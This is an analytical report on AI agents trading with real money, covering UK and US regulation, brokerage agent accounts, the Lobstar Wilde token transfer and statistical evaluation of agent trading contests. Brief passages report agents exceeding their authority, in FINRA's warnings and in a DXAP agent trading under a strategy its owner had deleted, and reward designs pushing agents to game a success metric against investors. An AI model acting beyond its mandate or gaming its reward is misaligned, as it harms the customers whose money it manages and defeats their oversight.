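To deal with this, Mills recommends that the FCA lead work on a framework for AI agents. The framework would set minimum conditions for the scope and limits of mandates and for how customers can revoke them. It would also set standards for the evidence that firms keep. A firm receiving an order should be able to check that the agent's authority is still valid and covers that order. Regulators and customers should be able to find out what the agent did, on what authority and with what result.

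Mills also describes three kinds of data that agents need. Goal data records what the customer wants, observation data covers what the agent can see about prices, products and the customer's finances, and outcome data records what the agent did and what resulted. A reviewer could answer many questions with this data, but it might not show why the agent made a decision. For example, an agent may have had a company's latest accounts available but bought the shares for some other reason. Mills does write elsewhere in the report that firms must understand the logic of a decision well enough to explain it.

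Stuart Breyer, chief executive of mallowstreet, an online platform for the UK pensions industry, focuses mainly on this gap in *When the machine moves the money*. He argues that a record of trades cannot show why a trade was right for a particular client, and that following the model proves only that "the model ran". He writes that the Duty requires evidence of good outcomes, so firms should record their reasoning as they make decisions. He would therefore meet a rule about outcomes with a better record of the process. However, he mainly means records of what people say in client meetings and investment committees. Those records would show why a firm gave an agent its goals, but not why the agent bought a particular share.

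Some agents may fall outside the FCA's rules. In a survey for the review, about 26% of respondents trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but few realised that formal routes to compensation would not apply. Mills recommends that the FCA consider reviewing the boundary of its rules within three to six months.

In a press release, FCA chair Ashley Alder defended the FCA's reliance on the Consumer Duty and the rules for senior managers. He said Mills's recommendations build on work already under way, but did not commit the FCA to any of them. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the FCA "will" review the boundary, but Mills leaves that decision to the board and executives. The law firm also expects the FCA to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026.

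### When results are a fair test

The best argument for outcome-based rules is that they are harder to satisfy with paperwork. A language model can write a persuasive memo for any trade, but the memo won't improve the price the client gets. This argument is strongest for decisions that an agent makes often and that can soon be checked against a clear benchmark, such as how to execute an order. Chang and colleagues' forecasting tournament, where accountability for accuracy worked best, also involved frequent judgments that could soon be checked this way.

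Results can also reveal harm that a review of single decisions would miss. The teacher's agent might sell everything once a month and buy something else, with a plausible reason each time. If each sale and each purchase costs 20 basis points, a $50,000 account loses $200 a month, or about $2,400 a year, nearly 5% of her savings. A reviewer who read only one of the memos might find nothing wrong. A firm that added up all its customers' trading costs would see the problem quickly, even in a year when rising prices left most of them with a profit.

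The objections to outcome-based rules are much stronger for the choice of a single investment. The result is mostly noise, and having more customers may not make the choice easier to judge. If an agent buys the same share for 10,000 people, they all gain or lose together, so the firm learns about only one choice.

Hindsight can also distort judgments even under a rule limited to foreseeable harm, because a harm looks more foreseeable once it has happened. CMS warns firms that the regulator may apply a "lens of hindsight" to harms that became foreseeable only later. This risk is smaller for trading costs and charges, which a firm can estimate before the customer buys, than for a market crash, which some earlier article will usually have predicted.

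Firms that expect to pay for losses may also become too cautious. An agent could avoid almost every complaint by leaving the teacher's money in a savings account, and she would never receive a statement showing the growth she had missed. Too much caution is already a problem in Britain, where 61% of adults with at least £10,000 to invest hold at least three-quarters of it in cash, according to figures Mills cites. Cash is sensible for somebody who needs the money next month, but a rule that punished every loss would push agents to hold it for everyone. This objection has less force against rules on execution or charges, because a firm cannot improve those results by refusing to take investment risk.

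Judging by results works worst when disasters are rare. An agent that sells options, as LJM's funds did, may earn steady profits for years before a crash wipes them out. Until then, its customers have good returns and little reason to complain, so the agent would look safe to a firm that monitored their profits. The firm has to examine how much the agent could lose, and whether its customers know this, while the agent is still making money.

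## AI agents connected to retail brokerage accounts

In 2026 several US brokerages began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts. The customer picks the agent, an AI company usually supplies the model behind it, and the broker fills its orders. When a trade goes wrong, it can be hard to tell which of them should be held responsible.

### What Robinhood offers

Robinhood, a brokerage popular with small investors, launched its accounts for AI agents on 27 May (Robinhood, 2026). A customer opens a separate account, puts money into it and connects an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents use outside services. The Information reported that Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July.

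According to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, an agent can, among other things, fetch live prices, check positions, and simulate and place orders. At first agents could only buy shares and sell those they had bought. Options trading was soon added, and by July cryptocurrency trading was on its way, according to *Is agentic trading safe?* from the financial comparison website Finder.

The agent can trade only in its own account, but Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that the agent can read all the customer's other Robinhood accounts. This affects what a reviewer can expect of it. If the retired teacher already had $30,000 of bank shares in her ordinary account, her agent could have seen them before it bought more.

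An agent may show the account holder an order before placing it, but it can trade without her confirmation if she has told it to. Her phone alerts her to each trade, and she can disconnect the agent at any time. These features help her monitor the agent, but they will not stop the first bad order because the alert comes after the trade.

The teacher's strongest protection is to limit how much she deposits. Robinhood lets customers set a spending limit on the credit card it offers for agents, but its pages on trading don't describe a setting that caps how much an agent can invest in one company. If she deposits all $50,000, her 10% cap on any one company exists only in her instructions to the agent. If she deposits $5,000 and keeps the rest elsewhere, the agent cannot spend more than 10% of her savings on one company, even if it ignores her instructions.

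### Who bears the loss

Robinhood tells customers that they "assume all risk" for their agents' orders. It says it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents", and that customers are responsible for checking that an agent works as intended.

Finder compared the published terms of five companies and found that all of them leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. The companies differ more in the controls they offer.

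| Service | Where the agent trades | What the customer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | A separate account | The amount deposited |
| Public | Inside Public's own brokerage system | Whether to approve each agent before it starts |
| Coinbase for Agents | A separate sub-account | Total capital, permitted assets and the size of each trade |
| Webull | The main brokerage account | No separate account described; the customer must check orders and positions |

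Coinbase's limits come closest to a mandate that the platform enforces. Public's approval step happens before the agent starts, so it cannot catch mistakes the agent makes later.

Investors may also overestimate what their insurance covers. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer, including $250,000 in cash, when a brokerage fails and assets are missing. As Finder points out, this protection does not cover a fall in a share's price or a claim about bad advice.

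Robinhood promises that if a customer disputes a trade, its support staff can compare what she asked the agent to do with what the agent did, but it does not explain how. Under the Model Context Protocol, a broker normally receives the agent's requests for prices and trades, while the customer's conversation with the agent stays with the AI company or on her computer. If a customer typed "never put more than 10% in one company" into Claude, Robinhood might see only an order for $20,000 of one company's stock.

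Robinhood has since added agents inside its own app, Finder reports. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* was written for employees testing such an agent before release, so customers may get different terms. It provides for Robinhood to log every prompt, response and action, which would make disputes easier to settle. The agreement still describes the output as the work of an outside company's model and states that it is not a recommendation. Under the agreement, switching the agent off does not cancel orders it has already sent.

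### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

One well-documented mistake by an AI agent with real money happened outside any brokerage. In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000, an X account and access to trading tools. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he told it to make no mistakes and hoped it would become a millionaire. Strangers created a token called LOBSTAR and gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens.

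The agent got into the habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sending it to people who begged on X. Pash, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, gives this account of what went wrong:

1. The agent's session crashed because the name of a tool call exceeded the model provider's limit of 200 characters. The software normally prompts the agent to save important facts before it shortens a long conversation, but it had no such step before a crash.
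2. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. It relearned its habits but not the fact that it already owned 52 million tokens.
3. A stranger asked for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana network, to treat his uncle's tetanus. That was about $320. The agent decided to send roughly that much in LOBSTAR and bought about $300 worth.
4. It checked its balance only after the purchase, saw 52 million tokens and assumed it had just bought them all.
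5. It sent the stranger every token.

The tokens were worth about $441,000 at the market price, nearly 1,400 times the intended tip. The stranger sold them within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers. The $441,000 figure therefore overstates what the agent could have raised by selling the tokens itself.

The agent failed the fourth review question, whether it executed its decision. It had decided to give away about $300 but gave away its whole holding.

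The agent was also badly informed, although the missing fact was easy to get. It could have checked the balance before buying as well as afterwards:

tokens bought = balance after − balance before

At about 0.8 cents per token, $300 buys roughly 36,000 tokens, so a balance of 52 million should have looked wrong even without the earlier figure. The agent's reasoning failed at the same point, because it treated everything in the wallet as its latest purchase.

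Authorisation is harder to judge. Pash knew about the small tips and enjoyed them, but he had also told the agent it could do whatever it wanted. "Make no mistakes" is a goal and sets no limit on the size of a gift. Pash's monitoring was weak too. He noticed the crash after the agent had been inactive for more than six hours, and he learned of the transfer when people tagged him online.

The agent could have checked what it owned before it bought or sent anything, so none of this was bad luck. The transfer was a mistake whether LOBSTAR doubled the next day or became worthless. The publicity set off a burst of trading in the token, and the fees went to the agent's wallet. By the end of the day the wallet held more than $300,000, six times what Pash had put in, so a reviewer who looked only at the balance would have judged the weekend a great success.

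BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) also cites analyses that attribute the transfer to a decimal error, in which the agent confused 52,439 tokens with 52.4 million. Pash is more likely to be right about the cause because he could examine the agent's files, though he was also explaining his own oversight. The agent sent the wrong amount under either explanation, so the verdict is the same. A wallet-enforced limit of $1,000 per transfer would have stopped the payment.

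The tools that Robinhood lists do not let an agent give shares away, so this exact mistake could not happen there, but a similar one could. Suppose the teacher's agent owns 200 shares of a company, buys four more and then decides to sell those four. If it has lost its memory and mistakes the whole holding for its latest purchase, it will sell 204. A simulated order would show the number, but the agent would already be treating it as correct.

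### FINRA's 2026 oversight report

FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026 (FINRA, 2025), published more than five months before Robinhood's launch, includes a section on AI agents. FINRA warns that agents may exceed the authority a user gave them or meant to give them. Their reasoning may involve so many steps that the result is hard to trace. General-purpose agents may also lack the specialist knowledge that a task needs.

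A badly designed reward, the score an AI system is trained to maximise, can push an agent towards decisions that hurt investors. For example, an agent rewarded for its share of profitable trades might sell every rising investment early and hold the falling ones. Nine gains of $10 and one loss of $200 would give it a 90% success rate but leave the customer $110 poorer.

FINRA suggests firms consider where a person should oversee the agent, how to track its actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it can do. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing prompts and outputs, and recording which model version the firm used and when.

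The report states that it creates no new legal requirements, so a broker that ignores one of its suggestions breaks a rule only if an existing rule already required the same thing. FINRA's existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology, and Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed system for supervising its business. FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, made the same point at a conference covered in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He added that accountable people at firms would matter even more as agents gain autonomy.

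FINRA addresses its section on agents to firms "exploring and developing" them. It also expects brokers to supervise work they outsource to vendors. An agent that a customer connects to her own account fits neither case well, because the broker did not build, contract for or choose it.

### Duties that depend on a recommendation

A US broker owes some duties whenever it handles a customer's order. Others begin only when somebody recommends an investment or gives advice.

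| Duty | What triggers it | If the customer's own agent chose the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Best execution | A customer's order | Applies |
| Market access controls | Direct access to an exchange | Apply to the broker with that access |
| Record-keeping | The broker's business, including orders | Applies to the order, but probably not to an outside agent's reasoning |
| Supervision | The broker's business | Applies to how the broker runs the service |
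| Regulation Best Interest | A broker's recommendation to a retail customer | Probably does not apply, unless the broker recommended the trade, strategy or account |
| Fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act | An advisory relationship | Does not arise just from filling orders; unsettled for the agent's supplier |

The SEC's Regulation Best Interest requires a broker making a recommendation to a retail customer to act in that customer's best interest and not put its own interests first. An investment adviser owes a broader fiduciary duty of care and loyalty.

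If an employee of the broker recommends a risky fund to the teacher, the broker needs a reasonable basis for believing that the fund is in her best interest. If her agent picks the same fund, the broker has made no recommendation and only has to handle the order properly. Unless the agent's supplier counts as an adviser, perhaps nobody involved has a legal duty to ask whether the fund suits her.

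Robinhood's statement that it does not recommend agents matters legally, but a disclaimer cannot settle whether the firm has made a recommendation. Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids contract terms that waive compliance with the Act. A general advertisement for agentic accounts is unlikely to be a recommendation, but a message urging a particular customer to open one might be.

The supplier's position is less clear. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, asks whether an autonomous agent that trades for a retail customer gives "investment advice" at all. If it does, the adviser could be the developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the tool to customers. The lawyers think the SEC may decide this case by case through enforcement, with years of litigation to follow.

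Under the Investment Advisers Act, an adviser is broadly someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. A company that sells a general chatbot can argue that giving such advice isn't its business, but that argument is much weaker for a company that charges a monthly fee for an agent that picks shares. Coinbase has registered a separate product, Coinbase Advisor, with the SEC. According to Finder, the product needs the customer's approval before it acts and owes a fiduciary duty, though its terms still hold customers responsible for their own trading.

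Rules against market manipulation also raise a problem because many depend on intent. Spoofing, for instance, means placing an order intending to cancel it before anyone accepts it. According to LexBlog, it is unclear who has that intention when an agent devises the tactic itself. The judges in *Quoine*, by contrast, could question the man who had chosen the price. Hall (2026) observes in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* that securities law often assumes an identifiable human made the decision and stayed in control.

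### The House letter and what followed

On 23 June 2026 seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent 13 questions to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Foster (2026), asked for written answers by 31 July. Several of the questions bear directly on reviewing a bad trade:

- Has the SEC required or recommended safeguards such as position limits, approval of trades, transaction logs and a process for customer disputes?
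- Does a customer's use of an outside agent change or remove any of the broker's duties, including best execution, supervision, record-keeping and Regulation Best Interest?
- When must an agent or its developer register as a broker or adviser?
- Will agents, or the companies behind them, have to act in the user's best interest and keep records of their transactions and recommendations?

The members also asked whether the SEC has enough legal power to deal with agentic trading or needs Congress to act. They urged the agency to revisit its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which it withdrew in 2025.

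There is no known public reply, and no known SEC or FINRA rule specifically for agents that customers connect themselves. The closest SEC document is its list of examination priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, released on 23 October 2026, which now uses the term "super intelligence" for AI. According to Katten's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026), examiners will check whether firms' statements about AI are accurate and match their controls, and whether algorithms produce advice or recommendations that fit the investor's profile or stated strategy. Mayer Brown's *SEC Division Of Examinations Announces Fiscal Year 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026) adds that Regulation Best Interest remains a focus.

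Examiners could therefore ask Robinhood to prove that its support staff can compare an instruction with a trade. The test for advice is less useful to a customer whose outside agent chose badly, because it covers how firms use AI. The head of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to wait for guidance, which might be "too limited and too late" (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*).

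Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies the Consumer Duty to authorised firms and has also told firms to work out how they will recognise a customer's agent and establish what it is allowed to do, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

### Whether the customer chose the risk

Brokers have a good argument for leaving market losses with the customer. People who trade for themselves have always been free to make bad trades, and the broker who fills their orders does not have to judge their choices. A customer who uses an agent picks it, writes its instructions and decides how much money it gets. If brokers had to refund bad trades, they would probably ban agents or charge all customers to cover the refunds. Some customers would then return to the unofficial connections that Robinhood says its service replaces, perhaps without a separate account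 to limit their losses.

Some customers also know what they are choosing. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old whose agent looks for large options trades, scores them and copies the most promising. He says his account at Public grew from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months. The gain doesn't show that the strategy is sound, but he chose it, so he would have had little to complain about if the account had gone to zero because the options expired worthless.

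But customers cannot inspect the agent they choose. The House members note that the output of these systems can be unpredictable and hard to reproduce or audit. Robinhood warns that agents can misinterpret instructions or act on outdated information, but does not say how often. In the XY case, Jacobs found that the clients knew about the particular risk that cost them their money. The teacher, by contrast, knows that shares can fall but has no reason to suspect that a crashed session could erase her agent's record of what the account holds. Even Pash, who understood exactly how his agent's memory worked, did not foresee the problem.

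An investor whose AI agent loses money may not know that she has nobody to claim against. In Britain, only 40% of consumers recognise that they have no recourse after acting on advice from general-purpose AI tools, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

The customer's consent excuses some losses better than others. The teacher agreed to risk losses like the one on the drug maker, which followed a careful purchase within her limits. But if a fault makes the agent sell 204 shares instead of the intended four, she has agreed to that only in the sense that she accepted the terms. She could not have found the fault beforehand, and the agent's supplier was much better placed to test for it.

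The broker can also help prevent such errors. It cannot easily tell whether an agent has misread a set of accounts, but it can reject an order that exceeds a cap the customer has set, without judging the investment. Coinbase already offers caps on trade size. A broker that offers no caps has less excuse for relying on the customer's choice when an agent places an order ten times too large. Under Robinhood's current terms, though, the teacher would bear the loss on the drug maker and any loss from the mistaken sale.

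## What the returns of live trading agents can and cannot show

A customer who cannot inspect an agent can still look at its returns. Over enough time, returns separate skilled traders from lucky ones, but that takes far longer than any language model has been trading.

### How slowly skill shows

Investors usually summarise a trading record with the Sharpe ratio, which compares the average return with how much the returns vary:

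Sharpe ratio = (average return − safe rate) / volatility

The safe rate is what the money could have earned without risk, for example in short-term government debt. Volatility is the standard deviation of the returns. Suppose the retired teacher's agent would earn 10 percentage points a year above the safe rate in the long run, with a volatility of 20%. Its true Sharpe ratio is 10 / 20 = 0.5.

In a single year, luck typically moves the agent's return by 20 points, which is twice its real advantage. The error in the average shrinks with the square root of time, to 10 points after four years and 5 points after 16. Dividing the average by its error gives the t-statistic. By convention, researchers start to take a result seriously at about t = 2, which a trader with no skill reaches about 2.3% of the time. With an annual Sharpe ratio, the arithmetic is short:

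t ≈ Sharpe × √years

| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years to reach t = 2 on average |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |

Even after 16 years, the teacher's agent has only about an even chance of exceeding t = 2, because luck can move the statistic up or down. Recording the balance daily instead of yearly doesn't help much. It gives a better estimate of volatility, but the average return still depends on the account's starting and final balances.

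No language model will have a 16-year record, since suppliers replace their models within months. Testing a model on old prices can't substitute for one, because today's models have already learned how past events such as the crash of March 2020 turned out and would be trading with hindsight (ThinkAdvisor, 2026).

Very bad trading shows up sooner. If an agent trades so often that its costs give it a true Sharpe ratio of −4, it will reach t = −2 in about three months.

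### The best of many traders

The t = 2 threshold is meant for a trader picked in advance, but people often hear about an agent because it came top. Suppose 13 traders with no skill compete for 82 trading days, or about four months. A year has about 252 trading days, so luck alone gives each trader's annualised Sharpe ratio a standard error of √(252 / 82) ≈ 1.75. The highest of 13 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.67 standard deviations above the mean:

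expected best Sharpe ratio ≈ 1.67 × 1.75 ≈ 2.9

By the earlier formula, a trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 2.9 would reach t = 2 in about six months. But here, the best of 13 traders with no skill would have a measured Sharpe ratio of 2.9 on average. The chance that at least one of them passes t = 2 is 26%, and the best result would need a t of about 2.9 to be as unlikely by chance as t = 2 from a trader chosen beforehand.

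This calculation assumes that each trader's true Sharpe ratio is zero after costs, that returns are roughly normal and independent from day to day, and that the traders' results are independent of each other. The rare, very large losses of option sellers like LJM break the assumption of normal returns.

AI agents are likely to break the assumption of independent traders, since many use the same models and read the same prices. If every pair of traders has the same correlation, ρ, the expected best score shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), but luck moves the whole group further from zero:

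| Correlation between traders | Expected best Sharpe ratio | Typical distance of the group's average from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Agents that make similar trades tend to look skilled or unskilled at the same time. If 13 agents all hold technology shares and those shares rise, the result is closer to one lucky bet than to 13 independent successes.

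### Contests with real money

The best-known contest between models is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. In its first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each traded $10,000 of real money in cryptocurrency perpetual futures. These contracts follow the price of a coin, have no expiry date and allow leverage, which means taking a position larger than the money put up. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances that Nof1's founder shared:

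| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Together they lost about 30% of the money. (The contest's website showed somewhat worse figures, and Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%.)

The rankings could have been very different on another day. A log in Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* shows Claude's account up 23% on 20 October, mostly because of a leveraged bitcoin trade, but the account finished the contest down 42%. Around 27 October, DeepSeek and Qwen had each more than doubled their money.

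*Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) simulated random trading in the same coins, with similar leverage and a similar number of trades. About 10% of the random runs did as well as the best model had done by then. That already falls short of the usual standard of evidence, and the best model was chosen from six entrants. If six random traders were independent, the chance that at least one would do that well would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. Correlation between the traders would lower that figure, but it would still be well above 10%.

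Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck, and listed small samples, a short period and biased prompts among the season's flaws. It also found the models highly sensitive to trivial changes in the prompt, so each balance is the result of a model combined with one particular prompt.

Eight models then traded US technology shares for two weeks in four competitions, again with $10,000 each per competition. They lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable, according to ThinkAdvisor. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* quotes the founder as saying that the winner, Grok 4.20, made money in all four and gained 12% on average. Grok therefore had four of the six profits, which is harder to attribute to luck than a single win. But the competitions apparently covered the same two weeks, so one correct bet on the direction of technology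 shares could have made money in all of them.

Jim Moran, who writes the Flat Circle blog, has tracked 11 AI trading contests. Every one had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. Anyone who read only about the winners would greatly overestimate how well the models traded.

Agent Market Arena, which used simulated portfolios, shows why a record also needs a benchmark. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) combined four agent designs with five models, and each combination made one decision a day on Tesla, BioMarin, bitcoin and ether during August and September 2025. The combination with the highest Sharpe ratio on Tesla, 6.47, returned 40.8%. Buying Tesla on the first day and holding it had a Sharpe ratio of 6.00 and returned 46.9%. Over 42 trading days, a Sharpe ratio of 6.00 gives a t-statistic of about 2.4, so even a strategy with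 no decisions after the first day passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Qian, Peng and colleagues conclude that agents consistently outperform buying and holding, but none of their combinations earned as much on Tesla.

They also found that the agent's design affected returns more than the model did. The clearest case is HedgeFundAgent, a design whose reported returns on each asset were identical with all five models. It lost 29% on Tesla and gained 40% on ether. Either the model made no difference to its trades or the returns were reported incorrectly.

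### Testing skill by delaying decisions

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tried to separate skill from guessing by testing whether the timing of an agent's decisions matters. It gave 21 models live prices and news for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. Each model managed two simulated portfolios with no trading costs: one of 15 US shares and cash, and one of Polymarket contracts, which are bets on events such as a recession.

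All 21 models made money on shares, but only four did on Polymarket. GPT-4.1 had the best Sharpe ratio on shares, 2.64, but lost 34% on Polymarket. Over 50 days, that Sharpe ratio gives a t-statistic of only about 1.2, even before correcting for the choice of the best of 21 models.

For the delay test, Yu and colleagues recalculated each model's return as if it had held, on every day, the portfolio it had actually held *k* days earlier. They used delays of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 days:

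Δ*k* = return with a delay of *k* days − return with no delay

Trading on an agent's old choices instead of its current ones should reduce its return if the agent responds usefully to new information, but should make no difference on average if it chooses at random. On Polymarket, such delays reduced returns by about 2%, while on shares, a two-day delay raised them by about 0.03%. The authors conclude that the agents were not acting randomly.

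That conclusion is too strong for shares, where the effect was tiny and, at two days, in the wrong direction. Even the Polymarket result comes from one 50-day period in which all 21 models saw much the same news, so it is closer to one observation than to 21. Random choices give a difference of zero on average, but luck will produce a gap in any one period.

The formula as printed also compares periods of different lengths. A delay of *k* days removes *k* days from each end of the period, so the return for a 16-day delay covers 18 days, while the undelayed return covers 50. In a rising market, the shorter period would usually earn less even if the choices were random. A fairer test would compare the same days and shuffle the order of each agent's decisions thousands of times to see how often chance produces an equally large gap.

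Even a corrected test would measure sensitivity to timing rather than good judgement. A crude rule such as "buy whatever rose this morning" could pass if trends last a few days. An investor who picks sound companies to hold for ten years could fail, because waiting two days to buy would barely change the returns. Passing also doesn't mean that an agent is profitable, as the Polymarket losses show.

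### Two large fleets

The largest published record of live trading agents comes from DXRG, a research group that builds platforms for them. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of agents whose owners configured them with written instructions and five sliders for settings such as risk and trading frequency.

| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
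|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | 26 February to 18 March | 8 June to 15 August |
| Agents | 3,505 | 500 to 599 in total, about 100 active at a time |
| Money | Real ether | Mostly simulated accounts of $10,000, with some real money |
| Market | 12 memecoins (coins based on jokes or trends) | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Model | One Qwen3 model | Mostly Qwen3.7-plus |

In DX Terminal Pro, 16.2% of accounts made a profit, and the median return was 0.492 times the stake. Owners withdrew 92% of the ether deposited, so the larger accounts presumably did better. Each swap cost 2.3%, so buying a coin and selling it at the same price lost about 4.5%.

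DXAP had realised losses of $217,000 by 26 July, mostly in simulated money. Without fees the loss would still have been $148,000, so trading costs explain only part of it. Barton and colleagues also compared the agents with human retail traders on the same exchange, Hyperliquid:

| | DXAP agents | Human retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable trades, over four days | 41% of 353 | 50% of 16,009 |
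| Profitable accounts, over a week | 15% of 117 | 53% of 4,828 |
| Median return per trade | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Share of trades betting on a rise | About 78% | About 60% |

The gap in win rates is less certain than it looks, because trades made on the same day depend on the same market. Treating the 353 trades as independent gives a margin of error of about 5 points on the 41%, but Barton and colleagues found that this assumption made their error ranges about 2.5 times too narrow. The same correction here gives a margin of about 13 points, so the agents' true win rate could easily be 50%. The agents also bet on rising prices more often, so a few days of falling prices would hurt them more. The human traders came from a leaderboard, which may leave out some of the worst.

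For the same reason, the number of agents is a poor guide to the amount of evidence. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active DX Terminal Pro accounts bought the same coin within an hour. Small, arbitrary differences in timing also affect returns. When DXRG ran the same setup on schedules 15 minutes apart, one version lost $88 and the other gained $21.

The authors built both platforms, and outsiders cannot check the raw data, which contain information about users. Their admission that the agents lose money is more credible because it goes against their interest. Their view that the machinery around a model matters more than the model deserves more caution, because they build that machinery.

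### What the large samples revealed

These records could not establish whether any agent had skill, but they showed how the agents behaved. A reviewer does not need to wait years for luck to average out before counting how often an agent uses high leverage.

The clearest defect was that typical leverage did not change with the asset's volatility. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed DXAP positions into six groups by how much the asset's price had varied over the previous 24 hours. Median leverage was 5 in every group, although the most volatile assets varied 5.7 times as much as the least volatile.

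| | Calmest sixth | Wildest sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Typical hourly price move | 0.31% | 1.75% |
| The same move as a share of the money put up, at leverage of 5 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| Positions liquidated | 0.7% | 4.3% |

In a liquidation, the exchange closes a position because its losses have used up nearly all the money backing it. The agents also took slightly larger positions in more volatile assets. All of this was visible when they placed their orders, so the criticism doesn't depend on hindsight.

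Of the 205 liquidations, 128 came from agents that followed a momentum strategy (buying what has recently risen) with the trading-frequency slider at its maximum, though those agents held only about 11% of the positions. These figures imply that about 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of other agents' positions. Momentum agents with lower frequency settings had 411 positions and no liquidations. But owners chose these settings, so people who wanted frequent trading may also have written riskier instructions, and lowering the slider might not remove all the danger.

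DXAP's asset display gives better evidence of cause and effect. It showed agents the three biggest risers, the three biggest fallers and the three most traded assets. The third-biggest riser and the fourth are usually very similar, but only the third appeared on the list, and agents chose it 1.75 times as often as the fourth. The display therefore influenced what agents bought, though it had no clear effect on their profits.

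Another of the study's findings relies more on hindsight. About 43% of positions were at least 3% ahead at some point within 24 hours, and nearly half of those closed at a loss. Nobody could have known the best moment to sell, so judging the agents against it would be outcome bias. A rule fixed in advance is a fairer comparison. Selling automatically at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position, mostly by preventing liquidations. Even so, none of the 16 exit rules tested would have made the fleet profitable.

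### Reviewing the settings and the platform

On DXAP, the risk slider and the owner's instructions largely determined leverage, and when owners named a figure, the agents followed it closely. A review that covers only the model's reasoning would therefore miss much of what set the leverage. If an owner asked for leverage of 10 and a normal price swing then wiped out the position, the model may have followed its instructions exactly.

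The reviewer also needs to know which instruction took priority. On DX Terminal Pro the sliders overrode the owner's written strategy, while on DXAP the written strategy often overrode the frequency slider. An owner who used the same settings on both platforms could therefore get quite different behaviour. One agent made 31 of its 32 trades under a strategy its owner had deleted, and was still citing the old text three weeks later. Those trades were arguably unauthorised, but to someone reading only the agent's reasons, it would have appeared to be following a strategy faithfully.

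Sometimes the platform was at fault. In one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without the automatic exit orders meant to limit losses. Even if the model had chosen those positions well, its owner would have been exposed to larger losses than intended.

Asking the model to be careful was a poor substitute for fixing the settings. DXRG required agents to state how far the price could move before liquidation. They did so for 45% of the positions they opened, but chose the same sizes anyway. The exchange liquidated 5.8% of the positions with such a statement and 1.2% of those without one. The statement did not restrain the agents, but it probably did not cause the losses either, since agents may have made it more often when planning aggressive trades.

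These findings also affect who should answer for a loss. An owner, who sees only one account, is unlikely to discover that a combination of two settings is unusually dangerous, but the platform can see every account. Once the platform knows that about 18% of positions under one combination end in liquidation, it should warn owners or cap the leverage, and it has a weaker case for saying that they chose the risk.

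### Replaying 416 decisions

To test whether a better model would help, DXRG took 416 situations that its agents had faced over seven days and gave the same information to Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen3.7. It scored each choice by "regret", meaning how far its return fell short of the best available return. The models' average regret ranged from 2.633% to 2.644%, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

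Barton and colleagues conclude that switching models brings no measurable benefit at this horizon, but this does not prove that the models are equally good. The situations came from only seven days, and the researchers' own rule is to count days, not trades, as the units of evidence, so the test could have missed a modest difference. When a related test removed the option of doing nothing, all three models picked trades about as well as chance. Models that tie at chance on this task may still differ in other skills, such as reading a company's accounts. The replay also kept DXRG's own prompts and displays, so it could not show whether a stronger model would do better with other information.

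The result can still help an owner choose a model to trade on this platform. Running all 416 cases cost $203.61 with Claude and $8.25 with Qwen3.7-plus, and there was no sign that Claude's trades were better.

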